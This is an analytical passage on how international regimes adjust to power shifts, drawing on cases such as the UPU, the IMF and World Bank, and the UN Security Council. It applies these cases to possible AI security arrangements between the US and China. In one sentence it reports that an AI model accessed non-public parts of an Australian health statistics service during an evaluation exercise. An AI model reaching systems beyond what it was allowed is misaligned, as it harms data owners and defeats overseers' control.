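The clearest recent example of a member using exit to change terms comes from the Universal Postal Union (UPU), which has coordinated international mail since 1874. Its members set the fees that a country's postal service receives for delivering letters and small packages from abroad. Developing countries paid lower rates, and China still benefited from them after becoming the world's largest exporter. As online shopping grew, sending a small package from China to an American address could cost less than sending it between two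 American cities.

On 17 October 2018 the United States gave the required year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union. In September 2019, three weeks before the deadline, the members held a special congress in Geneva. They agreed that countries receiving large volumes of mail could set their own rates from July 2020, and that others could phase in the change from 2021. The United States withdrew its notice and promised the union about 40 million dollars over five years.

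The regime had adjusted to a shift in power. Its rates had treated China as a poor country long after that stopped being accurate, and ordinary negotiations had not corrected them fast enough. The threat to leave worked because it was credible, since the United States could have set its own rates outside the union. The United States also wanted one specific change, several other countries wanted it too, and the notice period gave everyone a deadline.

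The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 look different. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris Agreement. In February 2025 he ordered a review of every international organization the country belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). In July the government announced that it would leave UNESCO for a third time, effective 31 December 2026. In January 2026 it published a list of 66 more bodies it planned to leave, including the UN's framework convention on climate change.

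The list is long, but it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations to which the United States belongs, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, funds and coalitions. A few entries are UN bodies without member states, so the United States has no membership in them to give up.

The US government attached no specific demand to most of these exits. This makes them hard to see as bargaining, because the remaining members cannot offer what a departing state wants if they do not know what it is. The exits also did not follow any obvious change in what the United States could gain outside these bodies. Like the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, many of them reflect the preferences of one administration, and a later administration may reverse them.

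The United States stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes. Founders' privileges can obstruct a rising state, but they also give a founder something to lose by leaving. The Loop concludes that regimes should grant special rights to both declining and rising powers, since they need both. That would help regimes keep members but make it harder to take decisions.

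In May 2025 the remaining members of the WHO adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, after more than three years of negotiations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American exit may have made the agreement possible, but the United States took part in most of the negotiations, and much of the compromise was reached during that time.

### Does easy exit strengthen a regime or weaken it?

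There are good arguments for and against exit clauses, and Helfer traces the disagreement to timing. Before states sign, an exit clause works like insurance. More of them will join, and they will accept stricter obligations, if they can leave an agreement that turns out badly. After they sign, any of them can use the clause to quit when compliance becomes inconvenient, or threaten to quit to win concessions. Members that expect this will invest less in the regime.

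A longer notice period for withdrawal gives a state more time to recover what it invested in an agreement, but it also keeps the state in a bad agreement for longer. Suppose a state considers joining an arms agreement and converting a weapons factory to civilian use. Conversion costs 10 and saves the state 3 a year while its partner stays in. If the agreement turns out badly, the state loses 2 a year until it can leave.

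| Notice required | Savings it can count on if its partner gives notice at once | Most it can lose before it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 year | 3 | 2 |
| 4 years | 12 | 8 |

Joining is nearly risk-free with six months' notice, but the state would be unwise to convert its factory unless it trusted its partner. If the notice period is four years, converting is worthwhile even in the worst case, but a cautious state may refuse to sign. The right notice period therefore depends on how much members have to give up that they cannot quickly recover. Six months can be enough for trade agreements, but an agreement that requires members to dismantle weapons needs longer than the NPT's three months.

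Some states may prefer treaties that require long notice before withdrawal. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that the right to leave an environmental treaty insures a state against changed circumstances, while a long notice period protects it from others leaving suddenly. On this reasoning, a state will prefer a longer period if it fears its partners' exit more than it values its own freedom to leave.

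The Loop reports that organizations with exit clauses do not lose members more often than those without them, which gives little support to the claim that such clauses destroy regimes. However, founders may add the clauses where they expect few members to use them, which weakens the comparison. Omitting an exit clause does not reliably keep members in. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. It legally remained a party, but that did little for its citizens' rights.

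Withdrawing from a treaty also carries a penalty, even if the treaty doesn't specify one. Averell Schmidt examined treaties registered with the UN and found that after a state withdraws from one, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. He attributes this to damaged relations with those members rather than a general reputation for unreliability. The prospect of such damage may deter a middle-sized state that needs its partners, but it will deter a dominant state less because its partners often need it more than it needs them.

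Evidence that exit produces adjustment is mixed. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organizations, finds that the changes surrounding exits and threats of exit often strengthen the organization. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that exit alone rarely brings about deep reform. The UPU, for example, changed one set of prices. No withdrawal has yet redistributed votes in a major organization, and an organization can grow stronger without giving a rising member more control.

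Exit rules can help a regime absorb a power shift. In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, Meyer (2010) treats the difficulty of leaving an agreement as a choice states make when designing it, and uses this to explain why weak agreements often become more constraining. A state that expects to grow stronger may refuse a commitment that would bind it to today's terms but accept one that it can leave. Once the terms reflect its new strength, it has less reason to resist stricter commitments.

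Easy exit thus helps the rising state most, but it is most dangerous when available to the founder, whose departure is the one that threatens a regime's survival. In Ikenberry's account, strategic restraint also requires weaker states to believe that the founder will stay. This suggests unequal rules, with short notice for small members and longer notice or a penalty for large ones. The Loop proposes such penalties to limit powerful members' withdrawals, or at least soften the effect on those who remain.

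Penalties for leaving are hard to collect. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid its dues for the current year. It left in January 2026 with about 260 million dollars unpaid, and the WHO could not make it pay. A regime can only penalize a powerful member with something it holds before the member decides to leave, such as a deposit or control of a shared facility.

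## Why do some regimes adjust while others resist or collapse?

Similar rules can produce adjustment in one regime and delay in another. The IMF and the World Bank grew out of the same 1944 conference, have almost the same members, and weight votes. Yet Japan rose to second place in the World Bank in 1984 and in the IMF only in 1992, so something other than the voting rules must explain the difference.

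### How alternatives put pressure on a regime

Lipscy compares international regimes to businesses. A firm with many competitors has to satisfy its customers or lose them, while a monopolist can disappoint them for years. Lipscy argues that regimes also face different amounts of competition, depending on how easily states can pursue the same goal through another body, a deal with one partner, or their own efforts. Intelsat's history broadly fits this theory.

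Competition between international bodies is limited by network effects and by barriers to entry, meaning the need for money, expertise and authority before a rival can start work. Network effects make a body more useful as more states join, so a small rival has little to offer. When both are low, a dissatisfied member can credibly threaten to leave, and the regime either adjusts or loses members. If both are high, the threat isn't credible, and the regime can resist change and still matter.

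The earlier worked example shows why competition can lead to either adjustment or collapse. There, the treaty gives the founder 0.7 of the benefits, and each member loses 0.1 if the regime breaks. Changing that loss has two effects:

| Each member's loss from a break | Fall in the founder's power before the rising member can threaten to leave | Largest sudden fall that a bargain can survive |
|---|---|---|
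| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.244 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.667 |

When leaving a regime is easy, the rising member can demand new terms after a very small shift in power, so the regime adjusts early and often. But a large, sudden shift breaks such a regime, because neither the founder nor the rising member would lose enough from its collapse to make their promises believable. When leaving is hard, the regime can survive almost anything, and the founder can ignore complaints for a long time.

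### Japan at the IMF and the World Bank

A rival to the IMF would be hard to build. Lipscy told Stanford News Service (*Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*) that it would need ample money, access to sensitive information, and a membership broad enough to give it political cover. It would need that cover because a lender in a financial crisis has to impose unpopular conditions on the borrower.

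Asian governments have tried to build a partial alternative to the IMF. *US-Japan Cooperation on the Reform of International Organizations* (Lipscy 2011) recounts that after the 1997 financial crisis, many of them thought the IMF had imposed harsh terms because it underrepresented Asian interests. They set up the Chiang Mai Initiative, a network of agreements to lend each other foreign currency, and later merged it into a common arrangement worth 240 billion dollars. But a member can borrow only part of its allowance unless it also has an IMF programme, and no member borrowed from the common arrangement in its first ten years.

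Development aid is much more competitive because a government can lend for a dam or a railway by itself, and private donors and regional banks do similar work. In the 1980s Japan became the world's largest creditor. It raised its standing in the World Bank by buying more shares, contributing to loans on easy terms and setting up special funds, according to *Japan's Multilateral Assistance* (2016). It also threatened to withhold money unless it got a larger role. The bank gave a Japanese national a new vice presidency and tried harder to recruit Japanese staff.

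Japan made the same demands of both bodies but got much faster results at the World Bank:

| Year | Japan's rank in the World Bank | Japan's rank in the IMF |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Below second | Fifth, although its economy was the world's second largest |
| 1984 | Second | Fifth |
| 1988 | Second | Fifth, with talks under way on a higher rank |
| 1992 | Second | Joint second, with Germany |

The date for the bank comes from the World Bank's own history, and Multinational Monitor (1988) reported the gap while Japan was still trying to close it. The two bodies had the same members and internal rules, so neither factor can explain the gap. Lipscy's *Explaining Institutional Change* uses this close similarity to isolate the effect of the policy area, and finds that bargaining outcomes in the two bodies diverged sharply, as his theory predicts.

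Later evidence fits the theory less well. If it held equally for today's rising states, the World Bank should have made room for them sooner than the IMF did. But *Still in the woods* finds that rich countries' share of votes rose relative to their share of world GDP in both bodies between 2009 and 2014, even though both had promised the reverse. In both, some countries had at least six times as many votes relative to their GDP as others. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) finds that China, India and Indonesia are still markedly underrepresented at the Bank.

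China had alternatives to the World Bank. It lends heavily itself, and it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. Lipscy can reply that his theory predicts either adjustment or a loss of business to rivals, and that the World Bank lost business. But a theory that allows both outcomes is hard to refute unless it also predicts which will occur. The United States and its allies may have cared less about losing some lending to a Chinese-led bank than about losing votes to China. If so, competition gives a rising member leverage only when the incumbents mind losing its business.

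A member's interest in adjustment can change quickly, as Japan's later conduct shows. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the IMF's formula would drop Japan from second to fourth in quota share, behind China and Germany. Japan supported increasing the IMF's funding but insisted on keeping the existing shares.

### The League of Nations and the Security Council

Lipscy also compares the League of Nations, founded in 1920, with the UN Security Council. The League's council also had permanent and elected members, but it could add permanent seats with the approval of a majority of the League's assembly. It gave one to Germany in 1926 and another to the Soviet Union in 1934. Judged by its formal rules alone, the League was much better equipped than the UN to absorb shifts in power.

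Adding seats created new grievances. When the League planned to give Germany a permanent seat, Brazil and Spain demanded the same and announced they would leave. Brazil complained that every other continent had a permanent seat and the Americas had none. The League offered them "semi-permanent" seats, which they could keep as long as the assembly re-elected them. Both refused. Spain later changed its mind, but Brazil never returned.

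More than a dozen states eventually left the League, including three with permanent seats. Japan and Germany gave notice in 1933, and Italy did so in 1937. In Lipscy's theory, they left because they had little to lose. The League could do little without unanimity, and states could seek security through alliances or their own armies.

The Security Council is harder to replace, because its decisions bind every UN member and it can authorize the use of force. A state that left would still face sanctions that the council imposed and other states enforced. The council's permanent membership has therefore stayed fixed while power has shifted substantially among states. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2 percent and Russia 1.6 percent. By one widely used index of national capabilities, Japan has outranked France and Britain since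 about the 1970s.

Exclusion from permanent membership of the UN Security Council has practical effects as well as symbolic ones. Japanese diplomats told Lipscy that without a permanent seat they had missed internal discussions and lost chances to shape resolutions on North Korea. Yet no dissatisfied state has left the UN for good, and Indonesia, which withdrew in 1965, came back the next year.

The UN Charter also makes it very hard to change who has a permanent seat. An amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Members have enlarged the council only once, in 1965, when they raised elected seats from six to ten. In 2022 President Biden endorsed new permanent seats for Africa and Latin America, in addition to the seats for Japan, Germany and India that the United States already supported (Patrick 2023, *Cutting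 the Gordian Knot*), but no amendment has followed.

Members also disagree on what should qualify a state for a seat. Lipscy points out that having no criterion favours the status quo. He thinks economic size would cause fewer problems as a criterion than military strength, and a ranking by price-adjusted GDP roughly matches common judgements about which states are great powers.

The UN Security Council has made one large adjustment without an amendment. In 1971 the UN's members recognized the government in Beijing instead of Taipei's as China's representative, which gave a veto to what became the most important rising state of the next half-century. If Taipei had kept the seat, the gap between the council's membership and the distribution of power would be far wider today.

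This comparison is a weaker test than the one between the IMF and the World Bank, because the League and the UN differ in too many ways. The United States never joined the League, and nuclear weapons have made war between great powers far more dangerous since 1945. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the UN's founders also gave the great powers the veto to avoid the League's fate. The veto keeps those powers in by letting them block council action against them, so their continued membership is weak evidence of whether the regime restrains them.

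Better rules on seats probably could not have saved the League either. Japan left after the League rejected its conquest of Manchuria, and Germany wanted to rearm. The League could have kept them only by dropping the restraints it existed to enforce.

The Security Council's hold on its members may not be permanent either, because states give up less by working around the council when it is less able to act. Russia's veto prevented it from acting on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Crisis Group's *The UN Security Council in the New Era of Great Power Competition* (2024) judged it unclear whether the council would crumble or adapt.

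### Control that formal rules do not show

Votes and seats give members only part of their control. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international organizations run on two sets of rules. Formal rules govern ordinary business and give weaker members a real say, while informal rules let the leading state override normal procedure when it cares enough about the result. The leading state accepts fewer votes than its power would justify because it can still get its way on the issues that matter most to it. The other members accept the overrides because they want the leading state to stay.

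The IMF's loan to Mexico in early 1995 is an example. Mexico was running out of dollars, and a collapse there would have hurt the United States. Under American pressure, the IMF approved $17.8 billion, about seven times Mexico's quota and by far the largest loan the IMF had ever made. Several European governments abstained in protest at how little time they had to consider it. Stone also finds that countries politically important to the United States tend to get IMF loans with fewer conditions.

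Informal control lasts only if the leading state uses it sparingly. Suppose a weaker member gains 10 a year from a regime and loses 2 each time the leader overrides the rules. If its best alternative is worth 3, it will accept three overrides a year, which leave it with 4. If its alternative improves to 7, it will accept only one. Even if the rules stay the same, the leader then has to give up two overrides a year or lose the member.

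A regime can absorb some of a power shift without redistributing votes, as when its founder informally holds back from using its influence. A founder can also give up votes but keep informal influence through its nationals on the staff or the location of the headquarters. Intelsat's voting figures, for example, do not show how much influence American engineers had over its choices. Informal restraint is easier to reverse than a change in votes, because a rising member has no legal claim to restraint that the founder never promised in writing.

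In *Trading Privileges for Support* (2019), Kruck and Zangl study strategic co-optation, in which established powers give a rising state privileges within a regime in return for its support of that regime. India seems to have made such a bargain when it accepted inspections of its civilian reactors in return for an exemption from the ban on nuclear trade.

Trading privileges for a rising state's support can fail because the privileges are hard to withdraw once granted, while the rising state can withdraw its support at any time. Established powers therefore face the same commitment problem as a declining founder. The trade can also fail if a third state would lose from it. Germany and Japan might have supported the Security Council more actively in return for permanent seats, but Italy and South Korea had reasons to oppose a rival's promotion.

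Privileges are easier to grant when they take nothing from other members. In 2011 the IMF created an additional deputy managing director post for Zhu Min, a Chinese official. In 2016 it added China's currency to the basket of currencies that determines the value of its reserve asset. Neither step reduced another member's votes or increased China's ability to block decisions.

Informal bodies offer another way to make room for a rising state. *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) examines groups such as the G20, whose members meet regularly but have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. These groups can add a member by inviting it, without amending a treaty. When the 2008 financial crisis required China's cooperation, the G20's leaders began to meet, and within weeks China, India and Brazil sat with the rich countries of the G7. Removing a member is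 just as simple. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other members of the G8 stopped inviting it and became the G7 again.

Informal groups such as the G20 can reach political agreement on a formal change, but they can't enact it. In October 2010 the G20's finance ministers agreed to shift more than 6 percent of IMF quotas to underrepresented and emerging economies, but the change could not take effect until the United States ratified it. Informal groups also cannot bind their members, so they are poorly suited to restraints that a member will be tempted to break.

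### Do flexible regimes last longer?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020), a study of about 560 intergovernmental organizations created since 1815, finds that more than a third have ended. Her *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021) finds that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause, and that organizations were more vulnerable if they were new, had few members or lacked a central structure.

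Debre and Dijkstra (2021) test the effect of flexibility more directly in *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order*. They followed 150 organizations from 1945 to 2018 and recorded how much flexibility the founding treaties allowed. Flexibility had no detectable effect on survival. They call this surprising, because states write flexibility clauses to cope with shocks.

Secretariat size was the only feature that clearly mattered for survival. Debre and Dijkstra reason that a large staff can respond to pressure in ways a small one cannot, such as finding new tasks or winning over governments. If so, an organization adapts more through its officials' actions than through its treaty's provisions. They also distinguish organizations that died without being replaced from those that members replaced. Replacement was more common among organizations whose members disagreed more and among those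 that were less developed.

A regime that is replaced has not necessarily failed. The WTO replaced the GATT but kept and extended its rules, whereas the Wassenaar Arrangement imposed weaker restraints than CoCom, which it replaced. Counting the organizations that ended would include both the GATT and CoCom but would not show what happened to their rules.

Alliances provide evidence closer to security regimes. In *Terminating Alliances* (2007), Leeds and Savun use data going back to 1816 to study why states break alliances in violation of their terms. They find that a violation is more likely after a member's power changes, its political institutions change, or it forms a new alliance with an outsider. Democracies are less likely to break their alliances. These results support two ideas from the theory of power shifts, that an agreement becomes harder to keep when power changes and when a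 member has a better outside option.

The definition of failure also matters in the alliance data. If failure means breaking the agreement, an alliance that a member abandons in its sixth year has failed, even though it lasted longer than a five-year alliance that expired on schedule. Short terms can therefore reduce violations simply by ending agreements before conditions change. This may help allies that want to know what they can rely on, but it does not keep them together.

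### Why survival is hard to interpret

States choose the design of their agreements, and they tend to choose flexible ones where they expect trouble. Patients who take medicine are sicker on average than people who don't, even if the medicine works. Suppose flexibility halves the risk that a regime ends, whatever its subject, but most flexible regimes deal with turbulent subjects:

| | Rigid regimes | Rigid regimes that end | Flexible regimes | Flexible regimes that end |
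|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm subjects | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Turbulent subjects | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All subjects | 100 | 16 (16%) | 100 | 17 (17%) |

Comparing only the totals would suggest that flexibility had no effect or did slight harm. Debre and Dijkstra's result could hide a real benefit in this way. Statistical controls help if they capture how turbulent a subject is, but they would need to capture how much trouble the founders expected, which founders rarely wrote down.

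The bias can also make a feature look better than it is, as it may have done with exit clauses. The link between large secretariats and survival could exist partly because states tend to give large staffs to organizations they value, or because organizations that survive have more time to hire.

Many surviving organizations also do very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray judged that only about 52 percent of the international economic organizations she examined were alive and functioning. About 10 percent were essentially dead, and about 38 percent were "zombies", which continued to operate but made little progress towards their goals. A study that counts every zombie as a survivor therefore measures how rarely governments close organizations rather than how well those organizations function.

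Correcting for this could change the comparison either way. In the example above, 84 rigid and 83 flexible regimes survive. If 30 of the rigid survivors and 10 of the flexible ones were dead letters, 54 rigid and 73 flexible regimes would still be working. But dead letters might instead be more common among the flexible survivors, if those regimes kept their members by excusing them from everything difficult.

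The null result is therefore weak evidence that flexibility is useless, but it counts against the belief that a well-drafted clause will save a regime, because a very large effect on survival would probably be partly visible despite these problems. The data also group exit rights, amendment rules and automatic voting formulas together as flexibility, although they work differently and each helps different members.

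Comparisons between similar regimes are more informative. Lipscy compares regimes with roughly the same members and rules but different alternatives. A designer would learn more from comparing regimes that had similar alternatives but different rules when they faced the same unexpected shift in power. Even then, the researcher would have to measure whether members changed their behaviour.

### What critics say about rational design

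John Duffield raised similar doubts about the Rational Design project in *The Limits of "Rational Design"* (2003). He argued that its framework was too narrow because it covered only explicit, negotiated arrangements and left out the tacit understandings that much cooperation depends on. He also thought that its list of features omitted important differences among institutions, and that its explanations neglected influences such as power.

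Koremenos and Snidal replied in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003) that they had deliberately limited the framework to a few variables so that its predictions would be clear enough to test. Researchers could add others once they knew what the simple version failed to explain. This is a reasonable research strategy, and Koremenos later added inequality of power to her own data on treaties. But it is less help to someone designing a regime to withstand a power shift, who has to consider power from the start. Stone's account of informal control suggests that Duffield was right about tacit arrangements too, since two organizations with identical voting rules can give their leading member very different amounts of control.

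Alexander Wendt makes a more fundamental criticism in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2003). He calls the project impressive on its own terms but points to explanations it doesn't consider. Some compete with rational choice. For example, governments may copy a familiar model or pick the rule that seems legitimate to them. Others concern earlier causes, such as whatever gave states their goals.

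Wendt also asks what kind of knowledge a designer needs to build an institution for an uncertain future. Research that explains past choices, such as Koremenos's findings on expiry dates, shows what governments believed would work. A designer also needs evidence of how well each feature performs and a view about which values the institution should serve.

Koremenos and colleagues accept that some of their findings, especially those on membership, call for new theory, but their rationalist premise partly answers Wendt. If governments choose carefully and learn from failure, a feature that they keep adopting probably does some good. That inference is strongest where governments make many similar agreements and soon see the results, as in trade, and much weaker for a regime that is the first of its kind or that will face only one power shift.

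## What makes an AI security regime harder to keep stable?

In an AI security regime, states jointly limit, monitor, protect or develop advanced AI to reduce shared dangers. States have taken only loose first steps toward one, so predictions of how it would respond to a power shift have to draw on older regimes. Those regimes had advantages that an AI regime may lack. For example, Intelsat could measure each member's use from the bills it issued, and its members' relative power took decades to change.

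### The case for using a temporary lead

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI tools could exist before autonomous systems that might threaten the world. People could use those tools to prepare strong defences before any such systems existed to oppose them, and those defences could withstand dangerous systems that appeared later. Drexler was thinking more of rogue AI than of rival states, but a state with a temporary lead could apply the same reasoning to its rivals.

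He has also argued that AI could make sharing its gains more attractive than fighting over them. Suppose a state has 1 unit of resources today. It would have 50 if it shared the gains from AI. If it fought for them instead, it would have 90 if it won and 1 if it lost. If the state values every doubling equally, sharing is worth 5.6 doublings and winning is worth 6.5, so fighting makes sense only if its chance of winning is above 87 percent. This reasoning is weaker for governments that care mainly about being ahead of others.

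In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use this lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to states that supported it. As more states accepted, the remaining rivals would eventually do better by accepting too than by competing.

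In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development. He still wanted the United States to hold back China's progress, partly through chip restrictions, but wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

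Amodei's 2024 plan works only if the coalition's lead lasts until joining looks better to China than catching up. If the lead ends sooner, the coalition will have given China a strong motive to build alternatives without getting an agreement in return. The US government seems more interested in keeping the lead than in trading it for a regime. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins".

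### What exists in late 2026

Pax Silica is a US-led grouping that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. The United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates soon followed (Hudson Institute, 2026). Ten more countries signed in one week of June 2026 (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU at about the same time (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

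The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. They "encourage efforts", "seek" trusted networks and "intend" to cooperate more closely. It has no rules on voting, duration, amendment or withdrawal, and a state joins by signing. The wording also seems to have changed without a formal procedure. The December text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* has a paragraph recalling Trump's call for American leadership, but the copy on a Lithuanian government website lacks it.

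In November 2026 ten states signed another San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that it covers goods, software and knowledge in the AI supply chain, along with ports, communications and energy supplies. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

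China is outside Pax Silica, so the United States deals with it separately. The two governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

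That exchange does not appear to have taken place as a separate meeting. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen two days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged coordination against AI risks. Neither report mentions a session of the dialogue.

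| | Pax Silica | US–China dialogue and channel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and the partners that sign | The United States and China |
| What members undertake | To cooperate on supply chains | To exchange views and set up an incident channel |
| Limits on AI development | None | None |
| Rules for changing terms or leaving | None in the declaration | None announced |

The incident channel is also incomplete. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents count or what should follow an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks should settle, among other things, deadlines for reporting, the information to be shared and consequences for failing to report.

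The two governments also have different long-term aims for the talks. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

Neither arrangement yet contains a restraint that a rising state would want to escape, so their survival is weak evidence of how well a real AI security regime would hold up. Their looseness makes them easy to revise, but they also don't protect a member if another changes its mind.

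### A lead shorter than the time between reviews

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap ranged from about four to fourteen months.

This figure means that Chinese models can be expected to reach a given level of ability about seven months after American models do. The United States could keep that lead for decades if both countries advanced at the same pace. But if China advanced 50 percent faster, it would close the gap by half a month every month and catch up after fourteen months.

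The table compares this lead with the intervals at which three older regimes adjust or review their terms. The last column shows the gap, in months of progress at the American pace, if China keeps advancing 50 percent faster.

| Regime | Interval | Interval as a multiple of the lead | Position at the first adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 1 year | 1.7 | United States 1 month ahead |
| IMF | 5 years | 8.6 | China 23 months ahead |
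| USMCA | 6 years | 10.3 | China 29 months ahead |

An annual recalculation would show the change just before China took the lead. A five-year review would come almost four years after that, and by then China would have had good reason to stop waiting for the review.

Rules that refer to particular abilities go out of date even faster. Suppose a regime restricts access to any model above a certain level because only the founder has one. On the average estimate, a rival will have its own after about seven months, even if the two countries' ranking hasn't changed. Yearly updates might therefore be frequent enough for votes but too slow for a list of restricted models.

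Governments could respond by meeting more often, but getting their consent to new terms is harder. Trump and Xi had already met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for December. The IMF's 2010 quota changes, however, took more than five years to come into effect, and the USMCA's first review was still deadlocked months after it began.

Very frequent updates would also reflect a lot of noise. If the measured gap can move between four and fourteen months, a formula that reallocated votes every quarter would often give more votes to whichever country had just released a model. In Koremenos's model of treaty duration, such noise is a reason to wait longer before renegotiating. An AI regime would have less time to learn from each estimate, and the estimates would also be less reliable.

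### Capability that other members cannot see

An updating rule needs a measure that every member accepts. Public comparisons of AI models cover only the models that outsiders can test, and a company may use a stronger one internally for months before releasing it. Suppose the visible American lead is seven months. If American companies hold back their best models for four months and Chinese companies for one, the true lead is ten months, but if the delays are reversed, it is four.

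The uncertainty is thus nearly as large as the lead. In the earlier worked example, no division of benefits could satisfy both members once their estimates of the founder's relative power differed by more than 0.2. Two governments with access to different secret models could easily disagree by that much, and each would have reason to doubt the other's account.

Secrecy also weakens notice periods. A state that had secretly trained a stronger model could wait to give notice until it was ready to use the model, and the other members would spend the notice period catching up.

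**Companies own much of the capability that states would bargain over.** This weakens any rule that ties votes or seats to national contributions, because it is often unclear which nation is contributing. If an American company trained a model in the United Arab Emirates, a formula based on data centre location would credit the Emirates, while one based on ownership would credit the United States. The company could also change the result by moving its next project.

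A government may not know what its companies' AI systems have done. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. An alert channel between governments would help in such a case only if the company noticed the incident and promptly told its own government.

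International regimes have had to regulate companies before. CoCom relied on national governments to control exporters, and a Toshiba subsidiary still sold restricted machine tools to the Soviet Union. Intelsat avoided much of this problem by owning its satellites. An AI regime without its own models or data centres would be closer to CoCom, and its founding state could promise only what it could make its companies do.

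### Models that a departing member can keep

A trained AI model is a file that anyone with a copy can run on suitable chips. A member that leaves an AI regime could therefore keep using a model it had copied, whereas a member that leaves a satellite consortium cannot take the satellites with it. A commentary in the Chinese business press, *中美AI合作有何新空间* (Zhang, 2026), describes two other ways to obtain AI capabilities. Open models can be downloaded freely, and distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can transfer some abilities without access to the original file. ABC News reports that the US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. China accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly.

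Penalties for leaving are weaker when members can copy what they would lose. In the worked example, a slightly larger penalty was enough for the regime to survive a large fall in the founder's power. If that extra penalty were the loss of access to shared models, a member could escape it by copying the models before leaving, and the founder could no longer count on the member to stay.

Amodei's offer of shared benefits also becomes riskier if a partner can distil a model from the service it receives, because each benefit may bring the partner closer to managing without the coalition. The founder can offer less, which makes membership less attractive, or offer more and lose its lead sooner.

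But a copied model goes out of date. If the founder's models keep improving, a member that leaves with today's best model will fall about a month further behind each month unless it can make its own progress. It also needs enough computing power to run the copy for many users. A regime that controlled a steady supply of updates and chips would therefore have more leverage over its members than one that shared a model once.

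### An advantage that might not fade

The theory of power shifts usually assumes that a regime's founder expects to decline, but with AI the founder could also extend its lead. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a small lead at the right moment might grow.

Suppose two countries advance at the same pace, one seven months ahead of the other, until the leader builds a system that triples the speed of its research. The follower reaches the same point seven months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as would have taken 21 months at the old pace, so the gap in ability has tripled. The gap in calendar time is still seven months, so a treaty that measured the lead in months would record no change.

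The follower then faces the problem that declining states usually face. In the worked example, the founder's relative power is 0.7, and the follower could lock in 0.2 per period, worth 2 in total, by breaking the regime now. If the founder's power is about to jump to 0.95, the founder will honour a share of at most 0.15 for the follower afterwards. That share and the follower's usual 0.3 in the first period are worth only 1.65 in total, so the follower does better by leaving at once. The founder would have to give it at least 0.65 in the first period to keep it in.

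If the founder could soon take everything at no loss to itself, even the most it could offer, the whole first period's benefit (worth 1), would not be enough. A promise to review the terms later would be worthless, because by then the founder would not need an agreement.

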